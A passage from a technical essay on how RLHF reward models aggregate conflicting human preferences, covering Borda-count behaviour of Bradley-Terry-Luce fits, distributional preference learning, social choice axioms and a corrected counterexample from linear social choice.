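The difference arises because Borda replaces each person's utility for an answer with its percentile among the available answers. A person who values a at 10 adds no more to its count than one who values it at 3.1, as long as both rank it first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be good or bad. It undervalues the low-income students' needs, but a rule that gave more weight to stronger preferences could let a few extremists decide the outcome.

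No method, including Bradley-Terry-Luce, can recover the average value people place on an option from data that record only which option each person prefers. Suppose a is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, so its average is 1. In another, b is worth 1 to half the people and −3 to the rest, so its average is −1. Half the people prefer b to a in both populations, so the comparison data are the same even though the averages differ.

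Noise in each person's choices carries some information about how much they care, which limits how far the Borda winner can fall short of the best answer. Halpern and colleagues report a bound by Gölz and colleagues for utilities between 0 and 1, where each person picks one answer over another with probability σ(ηd) and d is the difference in utility. When η is large, so that people nearly always pick what they value more, the ratio of the best answer's average utility to the Borda winner's can reach about η but never exceeds a constant times η². With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a ratio below about η/2.

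A Borda ranking also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the five-voter example, the three voters who want a to win could claim to prefer c to b. The totals would then be 6 for a, 4 for b and 5 for c, so a would win. Paid annotators who see random pairs have little reason to do this, but a company whose chatbot is on a public voting site has a stronger one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists resistance to strategic manipulation among the unsolved problems for voting rules that developers train from data.

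### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a way to detect hidden context, which they call distributional preference learning. The reward model gives each answer a distribution of possible values instead of one score. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and the probability that a beats b is

Φ((μ_a − μ_b)/√(s_a² + s_b²)).

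One version is Thurstone's model with a separate spread for every answer. In the other, the network outputs probabilities for ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. Both versions train on ordinary comparisons by maximum likelihood.

Comparisons can sometimes reveal an answer's spread, because an answer with a wide spread beats strong opponents more often, and loses to weak ones more often, than one with the same mean and a narrow spread. But in the earlier population whose two halves have opposite scores, equal means fit the data perfectly whatever the spreads are, so the method cannot detect the disagreement.

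The first test of the method used invented alternatives numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an alternative's utility equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, its utility is either twice the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin flip, so the average utility still equals the number. The standard fit followed the Borda count, as the theorem predicts. That count ranks the alternative at 0.8 level with the one at 0.35. The distributional models correctly gave a wide spread to the alternatives above 0.8.

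Their main experiment used Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot answers, in which some annotators were told to choose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The prompts originally indicated which instruction the annotators had followed, since most prompts in the harmlessness data were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To hide the instruction from the reward model, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite one. When GPT-3.5 followed the same instruction as the human annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

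They then trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B, a small open model, and tested them on 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful answer higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often, on ordinary prompts, the reward model gave the higher score to the answer that human annotators judged more helpful.

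| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BTL | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard BTL | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard BTL | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

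The cautious versions score each answer by the first percentile of its distribution instead of the mean. A harmful answer that is also helpful tends to have a wide spread, and so a low first percentile, because it rates well under one instruction and badly under the other.

The distributional models also estimated how much of the variation in value the text explained, where a lower share means more hidden context. The version with a mean and a spread gave 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. The other version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture, giving their lowest share on the combined data, but their estimates differ so much that they are useful only for comparing datasets under the same version.

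The evidence for the cautious scores is weaker. When the researchers scored answers by the mean, both distributional models preferred harmful answers more often than the standard model did, so all of the improvement came from switching to the first percentile. With that switch, the version with a mean and a spread preferred the harmful answer in nine fewer of the 187 pairs than the standard model did. The researchers did not train a chatbot on any of these rewards, so the jailbreak rate measures how the reward model scores answers, not how a chatbot would behave. They also had to create the hidden context by relabelling, so the experiment shows the effect of such a mixture but not how common it is.

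Scoring by the first percentile also settles disagreements, by favouring the answer whose harshest judgments are mildest. This is sensible when people object that an answer is dangerous, but when they object only on grounds of taste, it lets a small minority block an answer that everyone else likes.

The experiment dates from 2023, and its models are now old. Some later work tries to learn separate rewards for different people instead of one score with a spread around it. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes that each person follows their own BTL model and studies whether a single trained model can infer a new person's reward function from a few of their choices. Such inference requires several choices known to come from the same person, which anonymous preference data do not provide.

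## Which social choice axioms the fitted ranking satisfies

Social choice theorists judge voting rules by axioms, which are conditions a rule should meet whatever the voters think. We can judge the BTL fit the same way, because it turns people's comparisons into a ranking.

The usual statistical justification for fitting a BTL model assumes a single decision maker who judges imperfectly. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that this justification is weaker when the data come from many people who disagree, and that axioms give another way to check the result. In one of their examples, researchers asked online workers which of two patients should receive a kidney, pooled the answers, fitted one BTL model and used its ranking to help a kidney exchange algorithm prioritise patients.

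The table shows which axioms the fitted ranking satisfies when every item has its own free score. When people compare every pair equally often, the fitted model ranks items by Borda count, which makes most of the axioms easy to check.

| Axiom | Rough requirement | Holds with equal comparisons? | Holds with unequal comparisons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Respect unanimous preferences | Yes | Not always |
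| Monotonicity | A win never hurts the winner | Yes | Yes |
| Pairwise majority consistency | Follow a consistent majority | No | No |
| Condorcet consistency | Put the Condorcet winner first | No | No |
| Separability | Keep what two datasets agree on | Yes | No |
| Arrow's independence | Order a and b by votes on a and b alone | No | No |
| Independence of clones | Ignore near-copies | No | No |

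### Pareto optimality

Pareto optimality requires that if every voter prefers a to b, the output ranks a above b. A rule that violates this axiom can override a preference that every voter shares.

Suppose every voter ranks the items, prefers *a* to *b*, and compares each pair once. In each voter's comparisons, *a* beats *b* and every item that *b* beats. Across all voters, *a* therefore has more wins than *b*, so *a* gets the higher fitted score.

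In most datasets, each person compares only a few pairs, so Noothigattu and colleagues looked for a definition that uses only the pooled counts. They considered requiring a to score at least as high as b whenever a won every recorded comparison between them, but rejected this as too strict. If a beats b 100 times, b beats c once and c beats a once, the rule would force all three scores to be equal, although a clearly has the best record. The BTL fit puts a ahead of b by 4.69 points, with c halfway between them.

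Their actual definition requires more evidence. As before, let w_ab be the number of times a beat b. Suppose that a beat b more often than it lost to b (w_ab > w_ba), and that against every other item x, a has more wins than b (w_ax > w_bx) and fewer losses (w_xa < w_xb). The axiom then requires r_a ≥ r_b.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the fit scored a below b, and swap their scores. Against any other item x, the wins of a and b contribute w_ax ln σ(r_a − r_x) + w_bx ln σ(r_b − r_x) to the log-likelihood. The swap pairs the larger count with the larger logarithm, which raises the sum. With counts of 8 and 5 and logarithms of −0.9 and −0.2, the sum rises from −8.2 to −6.1. The same holds for the losses and for the comparisons between a and b. The swapped scores would therefore fit the data better, so the original scores could not have been the best fit. The proof uses only the fact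 that a larger lead means a higher chance of winning, so it also covers Thurstone's model.

The condition on the counts matters because the fit can reverse a preference that every voter shares if people compare some pairs much more often than others. Suppose five voters rank a, b, c, d, four rank c, d, a, b, and one ranks d, c, a, b. All ten prefer a to b. People compare a with d, b with c, and c with d 1,000 times each, but a with b only ten times, and the results match the voters' preferences. Then a and d each win half of their comparisons, as do b and c, while c beats d 90% of the time. The fit places a near d and b near c, so b finishes 2.03 points above a, even though a won all ten comparisons between them.

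### Monotonicity

Monotonicity requires that if we add comparisons in which a beats b and change nothing else in the data, a's score does not fall relative to any other item's, and b's does not rise relative to any other item's. Without it, an annotator who prefers a to b could lower a's relative score by reporting that preference.

For BTL, the axiom holds because each item's expected wins equal its actual wins at the optimum. Suppose that after the extra comparisons some items rise by more than a does, and let M be the group of items with the largest rise. M's actual wins stay the same, because only a has gained any. But every item in M has risen relative to the items outside M, and if the comparison graph is connected, people have compared at least one item in M with an item outside it. M's expected wins therefore increase and no longer equal its actual wins, which is impossible at the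 optimum. So no item rises by more than a does. The same argument in reverse shows that no item falls by more than b does.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved the result for a much larger class of models, including Thurstone's. Their proof is longer because the total number of wins no longer determines the scores. They assume that the curve that turns score differences into probabilities is increasing, differentiable and log-concave, and that both fits are finite and unique.

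Even under monotonicity, voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the five-voter example, the voters who want a to win can gain by falsely claiming to prefer c to b, because losses to c can only lower b. Extra comparisons of one pair can also reorder two other items. In one of the random four-item datasets from Noothigattu and colleagues, raising the number of times b beat c reversed the order of a and d.

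### Majority and Condorcet consistency

Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the output be that ranking. Condorcet consistency requires that if one item wins a majority against each of the others, that item come first. Condorcet consistency constrains only the top position, but it also applies when majority preferences among the lower items form a cycle. In these cases, both axioms prevent comparisons on other pairs from overriding a majority preference.

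The fitted ranking violates both axioms in the five-voter example, where three voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a. The majority ranking is a, b, c, but the fit gives b, a, c. The fit also fails a weaker axiom, majority consistency, which requires an item to come first if more than half the voters rank it first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same preferences, with colours as the items, and calls the outcome counterintuitive.

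Noothigattu and colleagues gave a similar example earlier, in which a beats b by 3 to 2, a beats c by 3 to 2 and b beats c by 10 to 1. The BTL scores are 0 for a, 0.316 for b and −1.256 for c, so b ranks first even though a beats both b and c. In this example b and c are compared 11 times and the other pairs five times each. The problem does not depend on this imbalance, because it also occurs in the five-voter example, where every pair has exactly five comparisons.

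Their general proof uses the fact that a small change in the votes makes only a small change in the scores, so it can give an option a majority over every other without moving it into first place. Suppose b beats c 100 to 1, while a splits its comparisons with each of them 5 to 5. By symmetry, a's score is exactly halfway between the other two, and b leads a by 1.56 points. If a then wins one more comparison against each, a majority prefers it to both b and c, by 6 to 5, but b still leads it by 1.22 points. The argument works for any strictly increasing, differentiable and strictly log-concave curve, so switching from logistic to normal noise would not avoid the failure.

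The team considered three items with a consistent majority ranking and drew each majority's share at random between 50% and 100%. The BTL ranking differed from the majority ranking in 16.6% of cases, and the ranking from Thurstone's model differed in 17.8%.

With equal numbers of comparisons, we can calculate the BTL figure exactly. Let the majority ranking be a, b, c, and let x, y and z be the amounts by which the shares for a over b, a over c and b over c exceed one half. The Borda counts are then 1 + x + y for a, 1 − x + z for b and 1 − y − z for c. So b overtakes a when z > 2x + y, and c overtakes b when x > y + 2z. Each happens in one twelfth of cases, and they never happen together, so the figure is one sixth, or 16.7%. The Condorcet winner, a, loses first place only when b overtakes it, so Condorcet consistency fails in one case in twelve. Real opinions are not spread evenly over the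 possible shares, so the rate in actual preference data could be much higher or lower.

When every pair of items is compared equally often, a Condorcet winner always scores above average in the Borda count, so it can never come last. It wins more than half of its votes against every opponent, which puts its average share above one half, and the average over all items is exactly one half.

Neither axiom constrains the ranking when the majority's preferences form a cycle that includes the top items. Noothigattu and colleagues regard their counterexample as a trade-off, not a defect in the fit, because the fit preserves a strong preference on one pair by overriding a weak majority on another.

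### Separability

Suppose two groups of annotators label separate datasets, and the model fitted to each dataset ranks a above c. Separability requires the model fitted to the combined data to rank a above c as well. The axiom is appealing when a developer merges data from several vendors, because it ensures that the merged data keeps any ranking on which all the sources agree.

Noothigattu and colleagues give a counterexample with two datasets:

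| Comparison | First dataset | Second dataset | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against c | 6:4 | 6:4 | 12:8 |
| c against b | 100:1 | none | 100:1 |
| b against a | none | 100:1 | 100:1 |

In each dataset, the only evidence about a and c is their direct record, so the fit puts a ahead by ln 1.5, or 0.405. In the combined data, c beats b and b beats a, both overwhelmingly, so the fit puts c above a by 3.90 points, although a won most of its direct comparisons with c. Noothigattu and colleagues consider this sensible because the combined data contain strong indirect evidence that neither dataset had on its own.

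This counterexample requires some pairs to be compared more often than others. If every pair within each dataset is compared equally often, the BTL fit ranks items by total wins. Wins add when the datasets are combined, so an item with more wins than another in both datasets also has more wins in the combined data, and BTL satisfies separability. Thurstone's model can still violate separability under equal comparisons, and did so in about 1.5% of the pairs of three-item datasets the team sampled.

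Noothigattu and colleagues point out that, among voting rules that use full rankings, separability characterises the positional scoring rules, which give points for each place in a voter's ranking. No such rule, including Borda, satisfies pairwise majority consistency. With balanced data, BTL's separability therefore rules out pairwise majority consistency.

### Arrow's independence and Luce's

Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives requires a voting rule to order any two items a and b using only the voters' preferences between them. If each voter's preference between a and b is the same in two profiles, the rule must put a and b in the same order in both, even if opinions of other items differ.

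In the original five-voter profile, the fit puts b above a. Suppose two of the three voters who ranked a, b, c switch to a, c, b. No voter changes their preference between a and b, but the win totals for a, b and c change from 6, 7 and 2 to 6, 5 and 4. The fitted scores become 0.54 for a, 0.27 for b and 0 for c, so the fit now puts a above b.

Luce's axiom requires that one chooser's odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on the menu. Both fitted models satisfy it. The odds of a over b are 0.74 in the first model and 1.31 in the second, whether or not c is available. Arrow's axiom applies across the two models, and it fails because they rank a and b in opposite orders.

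The difference also appears if c is removed from the original profile. Luce's axiom guarantees that a's chance of beating b stays at 42% when c is removed from the model already fitted to three items. But the axiom doesn't cover refitting. If developers discard the comparisons with c and fit the model again, the chance becomes 60%, the share of voters who prefer a to b.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, a rule that turns every profile into a ranking can satisfy both this independence condition and Pareto optimality only if it always follows one particular voter, called a dictator. BTL with equal comparisons satisfies Pareto optimality and has no dictator, so it must violate independence. Deciding each pair by majority vote satisfies independence but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Failing this axiom is therefore weak evidence against BTL in particular,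 because every reasonable alternative that returns a ranking fails it too.

### Independence of clones

Nicolaus Tideman introduced independence of clones in 1987. A group of candidates are clones if no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them. Under the axiom, removing one clone must not change whether a given outsider wins. If a clone wins, the winner must still come from the group after any one member is removed. The axiom prevents anyone from changing the result by adding more versions of the same candidate.

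The five-voter example shows how adding a copy of one answer can change the winner. Suppose at first that there are only two answers, a and b, and three of the five voters prefer a, so a wins. Then someone adds c, a slightly worse copy of b, which everyone ranks directly below b. Three voters now rank the answers a, b, c, and the other two rank them b, c, a. The totals are 6 for a and 7 for b, so b wins.

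Adding more copies of b can overturn larger majorities. If nine of ten voters prefer a to b, eight copies of this kind produce a tie and nine put b first. With nine copies, a wins 9 votes against each of its ten opponents, for a total of 90. Answer b wins 1 vote against a and all 90 votes against its copies, for a total of 91.

This method depends on everyone agreeing that the copies are worse than b. Annotators can agree on this even when the answers are nearly identical, for example when the only difference is a wrong date. If the copies were so similar to b that annotators chose at random, b would win only half the votes against them, and the method could not overturn any majority for a.

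*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies copies of this second kind. It assumes that each annotator follows a personal BTL model, and that two answers close together in some feature space have nearly the same reward for every annotator. It also assumes that the data are representative, meaning that the observed win rates equal the population's.

They call a method robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one gives the two answers rewards within δ of each other and changes no existing answer's reward by more than δ. This is stronger than Tideman's axiom in one respect, because it protects all the rewards and not just the winner.

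The regularised BTL fit fails this test. In the counterexample, 40% of annotators have rewards of ln 100 for a, ln 10 for b and 0 for c. Another 30% give the same three values to c, a and b in that order, and the last 30% give them to b, c and a. The table shows the average win rates before and after adding an exact copy of c. Each item's total includes 0.5 for a match against itself.

| Item | Share against a | Share against b | Share against c | Total | Total with a copy of c |
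|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

The copy of c is one more opponent that b usually beats and a usually doesn't, so b overtakes a. In the five-voter example, the copy instead helped the answer it resembled.

The majorities in this counterexample form a cycle, but the problem can arise without one. Suppose 60% prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to c, and 65% prefer b to c. With one version of c, a is well ahead of b. With four identical versions, a and b tie, and with five, b comes first.

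Developers can merge exact copies before training, but this does not solve the problem for near-copies, which are likely in reward modelling because language models often word the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues observe that the number of versions in the data then reflects how developers sampled and filtered the answers as much as what people prefer.

Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small test with a neural reward model. They used GPT-4o mini to write descriptions of Paris and to play three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. The standard reward model gave romance the highest average reward when trained on the original comparisons, but gave art the highest when near-copies were added to the data. They designed the test to show this effect, using simulated annotators and answers that fell into unusually distinct categories, and they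 make no claim about how common it is. They also propose a way to weight the data that restores robustness.

### When each pair has only one label

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works well in practice if it violates so many axioms. They note that developers usually pay for only one label per comparison, since a second would double the cost. They therefore assume that exactly one annotator labels each pair of answers to a prompt, possibly a different one for each pair. Under this assumption, they prove that the BTL fit satisfies both pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency.

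If each pair has one label, the fit ranks answers by how many opponents they beat. An answer that beat all its opponents therefore comes first. If the labels agree with one ranking of n answers, the top answer has n − 1 wins, the next has n − 2, and so on, so the fit returns that ranking. In both cases the top answer never loses, so the scores need a penalty or a limit to stay finite.

However, Xiao and colleagues define the majority in this theorem as the answer that won more than half of the collected comparisons of a pair. If a pair was compared only once, the "majority" is whatever that one annotator chose. The theorem therefore shows that the fit follows the labels when they are consistent, but not that it follows what most people prefer.

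The five-voter population shows how much the two can differ. If we draw a voter at random for each of the three pairs, the voter labels a as better than b with probability 60%, a as better than c with probability 60%, and b as better than c every time.

| Labels for a's two comparisons | Probability | Fitted result |
|---|---|---|
| a beats both | 36% | a first |
| a beats b but loses to c | 24% | all three tie |
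| a loses to b but beats c | 24% | b first |
| a loses to both | 16% | b first |

The theorem holds in every row. But a, which most voters prefer to each alternative, comes first only 36% of the time, while b comes first 40%. In the second row, the fit ties b with c, although every voter prefers b. If a single voter labelled all three pairs, as when InstructGPT's annotators ranked several answers, the fit would reproduce that voter's ranking, and a would come first 60% of the time.

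With more answers, collecting one label per pair can even reverse a unanimous preference. Suppose half the voters rank a, b, c, d and the other half rank c, d, a, b, so everyone prefers a to b. If we again draw a voter at random for each pair, the chance that a loses to both c and d while b beats both is one in sixteen. Then b has two wins and a has one, so the fitted model ranks b above a. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that Pareto optimality can fail under their assumption, though they define it in terms of the collected comparisons and their example is a cycle of labels.

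The theorem also treats each prompt's answers separately, whereas a reward model generalises across prompts. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has three answers, one each of types a, b and c, and the reward depends only on the type. Each pair of answers gets one label, from a randomly chosen voter. The labels favour a over b about 600 to 400, a over c about 600 to 400, and b over c 1,000 to 0. The shared fit ranks b first, as it did for the five voters, even though no pair of answers has more than one label. A real reward model pools labels in the same way to the extent that it treats answers to different prompts as similar.

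This makes the theorem a weak explanation for RLHF's success. Xiao and colleagues themselves call the agreement with the majority axioms "largely incidental", because it depends on developers being unwilling to pay for more labels. If developers collected labels from all five voters on every pair and trained on each label separately, the standard fit would always put b first.

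## Why a unanimous preference can be reversed when rewards depend on features

If each item's score can vary independently and voters compare every pair equally often, the BTL fit ranks items in line with every preference that all voters share. A reward model instead computes rewards from features of the text, so raising the reward of one answer also changes the rewards of others. The fit can therefore reverse a unanimous preference even when voters compare every pair equally often.

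### Linear social choice

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) introduced a model of this problem, called linear social choice, in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Rewards are again weighted sums of an answer's features, but now each voter has their own weights and ranks the answers by the resulting rewards. The rule that combines these rankings must also output a single list of weights. Rewards have to be linear in the features but not in the raw attributes of an answer, as *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out.

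Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so the ranking depends only on the direction of the weight vector.

A linear reward cannot produce every ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with three answers, a, b and c, and a single feature that equals 0 for a, 1 for b and 2 for c. A positive weight gives the ranking c, b, a, and a negative weight gives a, b, c. No weight produces the other four rankings, which put b first or last. If the feature is length, a linear reward can favour long answers or short ones, but never medium ones. A ranking is called feasible if some choice of weights produces it.

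More features make more rankings feasible. With two features, ten answers have at most 90 feasible rankings out of 3,628,800, because each of the 45 pairs ties along one line through the origin in the plane of possible weights, and 45 lines cut the plane into at most 90 sectors, each with one ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues note that every ranking is feasible if the number of answers is at most one more than the number of features and the answers are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). Training sets have many more answers than that. InstructGPT's had over 130,000, while a reward model typically has a few thousand features.

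The majority's ranking can be infeasible even if every voter's own ranking is feasible. Consider three specialist answers with features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and an all-rounder that scores one third on each criterion. Three voters have the weights (1, 0.2, 0.1), (0.2, 1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.1, 1). Each ranks a different specialist first and the all-rounder second, so the all-rounder beats every specialist by two votes to one. But its features are the average of the specialists' features, so any linear reward gives it the average of their rewards and never ranks it strictly first. Ge and colleagues give a similar example with seven answers, and therefore require pairwise majority consistency only when the majority's ranking is feasible.

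Pareto optimality does not need this exception, because any one voter's weights give a feasible ranking that respects every unanimous preference. So if a rule reverses such a preference, the linear form did not make the reversal unavoidable.

### The theorem

A loss-based rule picks the weights that minimize the total penalty over all voters and all pairs of answers. For each voter and pair, the penalty is ℓ(x), where x is the reward of the answer the voter likes less minus the reward of the one the voter likes more. For BTL, ℓ(x) = ln(1 + e^x).

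Theorem 3.1 of Ge and colleagues states that a loss-based rule with linear rewards fails both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency if its loss meets two conditions:

- The loss can fall below ℓ(0), its value for a tie.
- The loss is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex.

The BTL loss, the exponential loss e^x and the hinge loss max(0, 1 + x) all meet both conditions. The first condition rules out losses such as max(0, x), because setting all the weights to zero would minimise such a loss and tie all the answers. The theorem does not cover a rule that counts the pairs it gets wrong, because that penalty is not convex.

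"Fails" here means that the rule breaks the axiom on at least one profile. The theorem does not establish how common such profiles are. Incomplete data cannot explain the failure, because every voter in this model supplies a full ranking. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) makes the same point about standard RLHF.

### A counterexample with numbers

The proof uses six answers with two features each, and the first three are a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Two thirds of the voters have weights (1, 1), which give a, b and c rewards of 3, 2 and 0, so they rank a above b above c. The other third have weights (−1, 0), which give rewards of −2, −1 and 0, so they rank c above b above a.

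With two weights to choose, a linear reward can give a and b any two values, so the fit to these three answers is the same as with free scores. Set c's reward to zero. Matching the expected wins of a and b to their actual wins, per voter, gives

σ(r_a − r_b) + σ(r_a) = 4/3 and σ(r_b − r_a) + σ(r_b) = 1.

The second equation implies that r_b = r_a − r_b, so r_a is twice r_b. If we write t for r_b, the first equation becomes σ(t) + σ(2t) = 4/3, which gives t ≈ 0.468. The rewards of a and b are therefore 0.936 and 0.468, and only the weights (0.468, 0) produce them.

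We now add a close copy of each answer: a′ = (2 − ε, 1), b′ = (1 − ε, 1) and c′ = (−ε, 2ε), with ε small and positive. The table shows the rewards for ε = 0.01, which gives fitted weights of (0.456, 0.024).

| Answer | Features | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.936 |
| a′ | (1.99, 1) | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.931 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.480 |
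| b′ | (0.99, 1) | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.475 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.004 |

Every voter prefers c′ to c, but the fit ranks c above c′. The majority's ranking is a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, which is feasible because the weights (1, 1) produce it, so the fit also breaks pairwise majority consistency.

The copies hardly change the fitted weights. If ε were zero, every pair of original answers would appear four times in the data, and each answer would tie with its own copy whatever the weights. The total loss would be four times the original loss plus a constant, so its minimum would still be at (0.468, 0). As ε grows, the minimum moves gradually, and c stays above c′ until ε is about 0.07.

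The reversal remains in the fit because correcting it would raise the total loss. Giving c′ the same reward as c would require moving the weights to roughly (0.37, 0.18). For ε = 0.01, this would raise the average voter's loss by about 0.008 on the disputed pairs and lower it by only about 0.002 on the pair c′ and c.

In this example the reversed pair is at the bottom of the ranking, so it doesn't affect which answer best-of-N sampling returns. A reversal can also happen at the top. If we keep only a, b and c and add a fourth answer, (1.99, 1.02), which everyone prefers to a, the fit ranks a first and the new answer second. Best-of-N sampling would then return a, even though every voter prefers the new answer.

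### An error in the published proof

In the published proof, c′ is at (−ε, δε), with δ < 1. A voter with weights (1, 1) then gives c′ a reward of (δ − 1)ε, which is negative, and so prefers c. The preference for c′ is therefore not unanimous, and the printed example does not prove the theorem.

Nasipuri and colleagues (2026) mention in a footnote that the proof has an incorrect weight vector and that correcting it establishes the result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) corrects the error by setting δ to 2, as in the table above. Another repair is to keep δ below 1 and give the majority the weights (1, k) with k greater than 1/δ. For small ε, the voters then have the rankings that the proof requires, so the rest of the argument holds for every loss in the theorem.

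Rawat also simulated the corrected example with a 60% majority, ε = 0.01 and noisy comparisons. The BTL fit broke the axioms more often as he added data, and with 2,000 comparisons per pair it broke both in all thirty runs.

### Why the fit ignores something nobody objects to

In the example, the majority values the second feature as much as the first, and the minority is indifferent to it. Yet fitting the model to a, b and c gives the second feature a weight of zero.

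This happens because the rankings do not record how strongly voters prefer one option to another. Going from b to a adds one unit of the first feature, while going from c to b adds one unit of each feature. For the majority, going from c to b is worth twice as much as going from b to a. But both steps split the voters two to one, so the fit puts the same gap of 0.468 between c and b as between b and a. In the fit, one unit of both features is therefore worth the same as one unit of the first alone, so the second feature is worth nothing.

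Noise in people's choices would supply some of the missing information. Suppose each voter follows the BTL formula with the rewards above. Voters in the majority would then choose b over c 88% of the time but a over b only 73% of the time. The fit to a, b and c becomes about (0.21, 0.42), which ranks c′ above c. If all the voters' rewards were three times as large, their choices would be more consistent and the reversal would return. The counterexample therefore requires fairly consistent voters, and the theorem does not show that the fit fails at every level of noise.

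### The cone of the voters' directions

A linear reward always respects unanimous preferences if its weight vector is a sum of the voters' weight vectors, each multiplied by a nonnegative number, with at least one of these numbers positive. These sums form a cone. If a change to an answer raises every voter's reward, it also raises the reward given by any weight vector in the cone.

The converse also holds whenever some change would please every voter. If the fitted weights lie outside the cone, a plane through the origin (a line in two dimensions) separates them from it, so some change to an answer raises every voter's reward but lowers the fitted reward. In the example, the cone contains the weights (θ₁, θ₂) with θ₂ ≥ 0 and θ₁ ≤ θ₂. The fitted weights (0.468, 0) are outside it, and the change (−1, 2) raises every voter's reward but lowers the fitted reward.

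The condition resembles an older result in welfare economics. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a society's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever all its members are, then its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. A developer who knew the voters' weight vectors could average them. In the example this gives (1/3, 2/3), which is in the cone. But a voter's ranking depends only on the direction of their weight vector, not its length, so the rankings do not determine this average.

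Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, extend Pareto optimality to every possible change in features, including those that no training pair contains. This matters because reward models are used to score new answers. The voters have no unanimous preference among a, b and c, so the model fitted to those three answers cannot reverse one. But suppose a language model later writes an answer with features (−1, 2). Every voter gives it a reward of 1, compared with 0 for c, while the reward model gives it −0.468. Among training answers, the reversal in this example happened only when the two answers were very similar, but a reversal involving new answers does not require that similarity.

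### How disagreement limits the weights

If one set of weights ordered every training pair as all the voters do, the fitted model would respect every preference in the data. Scaling up those weights would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, whereas any weights that reversed a pair would have a loss of at least ln 2 on that pair.

Disputed pairs can limit the length of the weight vector. If voters split two to one on a pair, the loss on it is lowest when the rewards differ by ln 2, or 0.693, and rises without limit as the gap grows. If the feature differences of the disputed pairs cover every direction, as in the example, any long weight vector therefore produces a large loss. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this limit on length to a budget. Pairs with large feature differences or many comparisons affect the loss more, so they have more influence on the vector's direction than the unanimous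 pair c and c′, which has almost none.

Their minimal example isolates the effect by imposing the limit directly and using only one voter. In a version with numbers, the voter's weights are (0.5, 1), and the answers are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). The voter's rewards are 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the ranking is a, c, b. The fitted weights, however, must have a length of 1.

| Weights of length 1 | Reward of a | Reward of b | Reward of c | Total loss |
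|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.447, 0.894), the voter's own direction | 0.447 | 0 | 0.045 | 1.677 |
| (0.998, 0.056), the best fit | 0.998 | 0 | −0.094 | 1.344 |

Two of the three comparisons involve a, which is far from the other answers on the first feature. Pointing the weights along that feature widens both reward gaps. It also ranks b above c, contrary to the only voter's preference, but b and c are so similar that this error adds little to the loss. The fitted order becomes correct once the limit on the weights' length exceeds about 4.3, and with no limit the loss can approach zero.

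Regularisation also limits the length of the weights, so it could cause the same kind of reversal in data with no disagreement.

### Polynomials

Hollender and Kraiczy tested whether a more flexible reward model would avoid the problem, as the fit with free scores does. They kept the voters' preferences linear in the features but let the reward model be nonlinear.

Their construction is easiest to understand in a small linear example. Suppose two thirds of the voters care only about accuracy and the rest only about brevity, so the two groups' weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Measured relative to the first answer, the features of the three answers are (0, 0), (1.468, −1.936) and (1.936, −2.873). The majority prefers the third answer to the second and the second to the first, while the minority has the opposite ranking. The votes are the same as for a, b and c in the earlier example, so the fitted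 rewards are again 0, 0.468 and 0.936.

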